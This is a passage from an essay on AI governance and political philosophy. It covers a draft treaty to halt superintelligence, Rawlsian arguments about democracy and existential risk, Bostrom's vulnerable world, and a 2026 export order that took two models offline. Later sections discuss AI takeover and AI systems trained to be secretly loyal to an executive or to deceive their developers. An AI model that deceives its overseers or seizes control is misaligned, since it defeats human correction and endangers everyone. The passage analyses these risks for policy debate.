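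The agreement does not extend to measures that do little for people now alive. A refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilization might prevent extinction, but it would save very few of the people living today. Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend on refuges only what citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion a year. The parent could refuse to contribute without being inconsistent.

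The agreement also doesn't extend to measures that harm people alive today more than they help them. Shulman and Thornley's examples include very cautious regulation of new technology, which might deprive people of cures and longer lives. Delaying superintelligence can do the same. The parent and the utilitarian could both vote to spend $400 billion on cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If a year's delay in the earlier example cut the risk of extinction by the same amount, the parent would reject it because she needs a cut eight times as large, but the utilitarian would accept it because the cut is more than a thousand times what he needs.

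## Whether preventing catastrophe justifies concentrated power

People who decide that superintelligence should be delayed must also decide who will enforce the delay. If a single violation anywhere could kill everyone, the enforcers need a great deal of power, and many people who fear AI also fear governments with that much power.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty that shows how much power preventing catastrophe might require. It sets out how governments could carry out that autumn's call for a prohibition. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and consider a worldwide halt the only acceptable response to even a 10% chance of extinction.

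### What the draft agreement would do

The draft measures AI training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they take. Member countries would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Anyone planning a run of 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have to show inspectors the code and data, and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they chose low limits on computing because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

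To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would find every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a registered, monitored facility. Someone with 16 such chips would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

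Members would also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. They could not fund, teach or publish such work, and they would have to punish anyone who did it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues call this ban regrettable but necessary, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third every year. At that rate, a developer would need only 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a little over four years to match what takes 10<sup>24</sup> today. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and monitoring them would be much more intrusive.

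An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It could act only when both agreed, and either could veto the decisions of the technical staff. The two governments could amend the treaty for every member without anyone else's consent.

Members would try sanctions and diplomacy first against a country that pursued superintelligence. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even if it had never joined. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly and could not annex territory or try to change the regime. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters, and the remaining members could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence. The halt might last for decades.

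### Who would refuse to sign

A computer scientist who signed the 2025 call for a prohibition could still refuse to support this treaty, because it would let governments punish people for working on an idea. The United States already has a similar rule for nuclear weapons. Under the "born secret" doctrine, some information is secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. The AI rule would affect far more people, since Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top companies and 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Scher and colleagues would not restrict research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis.

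Other supporters would object on grounds of national sovereignty. India or France would have to accept rules that two foreign governments could rewrite. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, declare itself bound by the treaty without signing it, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan's most important industry would then depend on a council in which China had a veto. An American nationalist might be just as unhappy that a Chinese inspector could stop an American company from training a model.

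Someone could also accept all these powers but distrust the two governments that would hold them. A surprise inspection needs the Council's consensus, so either government could block one on its own soil. Either could probably also block a finding that it had attacked another country without good reason. To compensate, the draft lets the United States and China each run its own intelligence effort and see everything the technical staff learn. This helps protect the two governments from each other, but doesn't protect anyone else from them. Rawls would probably have called such a treaty a modus vivendi rather than an overlapping consensus, since each side would keep it only while it could watch the other.

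People who fear tyranny would worry that a government could use chip tracking and files on researchers against its opponents. The choice would be especially hard for those who endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which opposes both concentrated power and loss of human control. Scher and colleagues concede the danger but think the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might end up with power that nobody could challenge. They add that governments already conduct surveillance, restrict exports and inspect nuclear plants, but this won't reassure anyone who thinks governments have abused those powers. The argument about companies is stronger, but it assumes that somebody would soon both build a superintelligence and control it. Anyone who doubts this will think the measures give governments new powers without preventing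 much tyranny.

People who reject the treaty because it concentrates too much power might later have to consider one that concentrates more. Scher and colleagues warn that if AI systems learn to do much of AI research themselves, governments will have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

### Would Rawls's parties give up the vote?

Some philosophers think existential risk weakens the case for democracy even within a single country. Porter and Gibbons argue this from Rawls's own theory in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice for their society without knowing their own class, talents, religion or generation. He thought these "parties" would insist on equal basic liberties for everyone. One of these is equal political liberty, which includes an equal vote and equal access to public office.

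Porter and Gibbons begin with the fact that the parties don't know which generation they belong to, so they want principles that they would wish every earlier generation to have followed. Nobody would want earlier generations to have followed principles that left later generations in great danger, so the parties would care very much about existential risk. Rawls also thought people have a fundamental interest in developing a sense of justice and their own idea of a good life, which they can do only if they are alive.

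The second premise is that democracy may not always be the best system for reducing this risk. A single vote hardly ever changes the result, so most voters know little about politics and have little incentive to correct their biases. Politicians who need to win the next election prefer benefits that voters will notice soon. Porter and Gibbons don't claim to know of a better system, but they mention giving more influence to well-informed citizens or choosing legislators by lottery. They conclude that the parties have a reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice. Societies could then try other systems, just as Rawls let them choose between capitalism and socialism according to their circumstances.

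They limit the conclusion in two ways. The reason is significant but might not outweigh other considerations, such as the self-respect people gain from political equality. And citizens would keep all their other basic liberties, including freedom of conscience, so the argument does not support dictatorship or a council on which the Chinese government has half the votes.

The first premise is hard to deny, but the second is so weak that it could justify much more than Porter and Gibbons want. Free speech also may not always minimize existential risk, since somebody might publish instructions for making a deadly virus. Porter and Gibbons accept that the parties may have reason to drop other liberties that interfere with reducing that risk. Many people would take that as a sign that the argument has gone wrong. The argument also relies less on AI than one might expect. Rawls allowed the parties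 to use only uncontroversial facts, and Porter and Gibbons classify the danger from misaligned AI as controversial, so they rely on risks such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics instead.

Unaccountable power can cause an existential catastrophe as Porter and Gibbons define it, because they count permanent, worldwide oppression as one even if nobody dies. Suppose a country abolished equal voting, and this cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points but raised the risk of such oppression by three. By their definition, the country would have increased existential risk overall. They could answer that a system with free speech and courts need not become a tyranny, but once citizens cannot vote, they depend on their rulers to keep those protections and to admit that the experiment has failed. Porter and Gibbons leave open how long such an experiment should last and how anyone should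 judge it.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world and its critics

In 2019 Nick Bostrom described a danger that might call for even more power than the draft treaty does. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that such technologies exist, and that humanity will eventually reach one unless it becomes much better at preventing individuals and states from doing harm. For example, nuclear weapons might have been easy to make at home. If millions of people could each destroy a city, a few would probably do it.

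Bostrom thought a world of this kind could protect itself only through extremely effective policing and global governance. He imagined making everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials could send police or drones to stop an attack. He did not claim to know that the hypothesis was true, and he warned that building a system that a tyrant could switch on is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way.

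The draft treaty is much less intrusive than Bostrom's tags because training a powerful AI model still takes thousands of specialized chips, and governments can monitor those without watching everyone. That would change if research made it possible to train dangerous models on ordinary computers, so someone who rejects the research ban for the sake of liberty could end up facing surveillance closer to what Bostrom describes.

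Cremer and Kemp (2021) warned in *Democratising Risk* that an authoritarian state could take over a system like Bostrom's. They argued that his proposal was more than a thought experiment, since he published it in a policy journal and discussed it in a TED talk with more than 2.5 million views. A later version, published as a book chapter, describes a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by expanding their powers. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and it still underpins much of American surveillance. Fear of a sudden nuclear attack led the United States to give the president sole authority to start a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp conclude that this made the country less democratic but not necessarily safer.

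They also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster. That doesn't prove the powers caused the deaths, since badly run countries may use them more often. Their other argument, which applies more directly to AI, is that the organizations with the means to watch everyone, such as armies, technology companies and powerful states, are often the ones creating the danger. The draft treaty would put the two countries with the most advanced AI in charge of stopping that danger.

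Cremer and Kemp complain that researchers too rarely consider bans and moratoriums on dangerous technology, so they could welcome the draft treaty's aim and still object that two governments would run it without asking the public. They want citizens to decide which risks to take, partly because voters are unlikely to accept a risk that might kill them. They also believe that large, diverse groups often judge better than a few experts. Porter and Gibbons reply that this is true only if the members know enough, and they doubt that voters do.

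Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "democratic". Porter and Gibbons call a system democratic only if everyone has an equal vote, so they would not count a government of citizens chosen by lottery. Cremer and Kemp recommend citizens' assemblies as a form of democracy. But Porter and Gibbons also suspect that randomly chosen citizens with expert advice would overcome ignorance better than most other reforms. All four could therefore support giving such an assembly a say over AI, though they would disagree about whether it could replace an elected parliament.

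### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The US government used emergency power over AI in a much smaller case in June 2026. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 for the public and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5 for a limited group. On Friday, the government ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using either. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

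The Commerce Department relied on its power to control exports. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the country, and Scher and colleagues had named this rule as one that governments could use to restrict AI research. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing advanced models, but participation was voluntary. As Just Security pointed out, he could not lawfully have made it compulsory without authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress.

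Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). A senior official later blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said the order did not specify any security concern. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*).

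Organizations that seldom agree about regulation criticized the government's approach. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the supposedly voluntary system a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, made much the same complaint after officials reportedly completed rules for the system in August and kept them secret. Even before the withdrawal, the free-market James Madison Institute had warned that a government that approves models in advance can demand favours from the companies, including limits on what the models may say.

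These critics agreed on a particular case, as Sunstein would have advised, but they did not all want the same remedy. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected to "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" but accepted that governments should be able to block dangerous models. The James Madison Institute feared that any approval process would become a licence to operate.

Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. Four days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that, under government pressure, it would release GPT-5.6 only to organizations that officials had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied but did not want this to become the long-term default.

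A defender of emergency powers can point out that the government acted within days of the release and gave the power up after 18 days. But the public could not tell whether the order had prevented any harm. They also could not rule out a grudge as the motive, since the administration and Anthropic had been quarrelling for months over the military's use of Claude. The order also singled out foreigners, though a model capable of causing human extinction would be just as dangerous if Americans used it. The government was protecting national security, which overlaps with human survival but is not the same aim.

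### Rule by a few people or by AI

Whether people accept such powers may depend on which they fear more, a human takeover or an AI takeover. Hendrycks cited Tom Davidson for the view that a human takeover might be worse, and Davidson gave his reasons in rough notes early in 2025. He thought the AI models of the time were already more patient, honest and unselfish than most people. He argued that evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in our ancestors, whereas developers can choose what to reward in an AI system and can watch how it behaves. He added that a person who seizes control of the world is likely to be unusually ruthless.

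Davidson recognized an important argument that an AI takeover could be worse than a human one. If an AI system did take over, its training would probably have gone badly wrong, so we could infer little from its earlier behaviour about how it would rule. Human dictators at least share most of our emotions and usually want some other people to stay alive, whereas an AI system might have no reason to keep anyone alive. The parent from the earlier example could fear AI more because her children would probably survive a dictator, but someone who fears lasting cruelty more than death could fear the dictator more.

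Making AI more obedient would reduce the danger of losing control of it, but it could increase the danger of a coup if the systems obeyed the wrong person. In a longer report that April, Davidson and two colleagues described how a small group could use AI to seize power this way. Leaders have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey, but AI systems could replace them. A company executive could also train systems to be secretly loyal to him.

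### What people who fear both can agree on

To agree on an order of priority, people would have to agree on how bad each outcome is and how likely. Suppose that without a halt there is a 10% chance of extinction by AI and a 2% chance of permanent tyranny, and that a halt run by two governments would change these to 4% and 5%. The halt would lower the risk of extinction by six points and raise the risk of tyranny by three, so people should support it if they think tyranny is less than twice as bad as extinction and oppose it if they think tyranny is more than twice as bad.

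Scher and colleagues would reject the 2% estimate. If companies racing to build superintelligence are likely to leave a handful of people in charge, the risk of tyranny without a halt might be 8%, and the halt would reduce the risks of both tyranny and catastrophe. People who accepted that forecast could support the treaty without deciding which is worse. The disagreement is therefore partly about values and partly about what will happen if nobody intervenes, and neither part seems likely to be resolved soon.

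Measures that reduce both dangers are easier to agree on. Winter and Bullock propose several in *Radical Optionality* that they think both optimists and pessimists about AI should accept. A law that protects whistleblowers would help an engineer who discovers that a model is deceiving its developers or that it is secretly loyal to the chief executive. Testing and reporting rules could reveal either problem. Better security would make it harder for criminals or coup plotters to steal a model, but it would not stop a company from misusing its own.

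Winter and Bullock want governments to build the ability to regulate now and debate how to use it later. A person who fears the government more than AI may object to this order, because officials may use the ability in ways nobody agreed to. In June 2026, a power over exports was enough to make two models unavailable to everyone within hours.

Someone who fears both AI catastrophe and concentrated power might accept emergency powers if their limits were written in beforehand. The draft treaty includes some limits. In an emergency, its director-general could act alone to change the training limits, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. A country that bombed a data centre would have to publish its reasons. The treaty lacks an independent court that could overrule the two governments in charge. People who fear both dangers could agree to add one, but they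 would still have to decide whether an order to shut down a model stays in force until the court rules. Those who fear AI more would want it to, while those who fear the government more would want the judges to suspend it.
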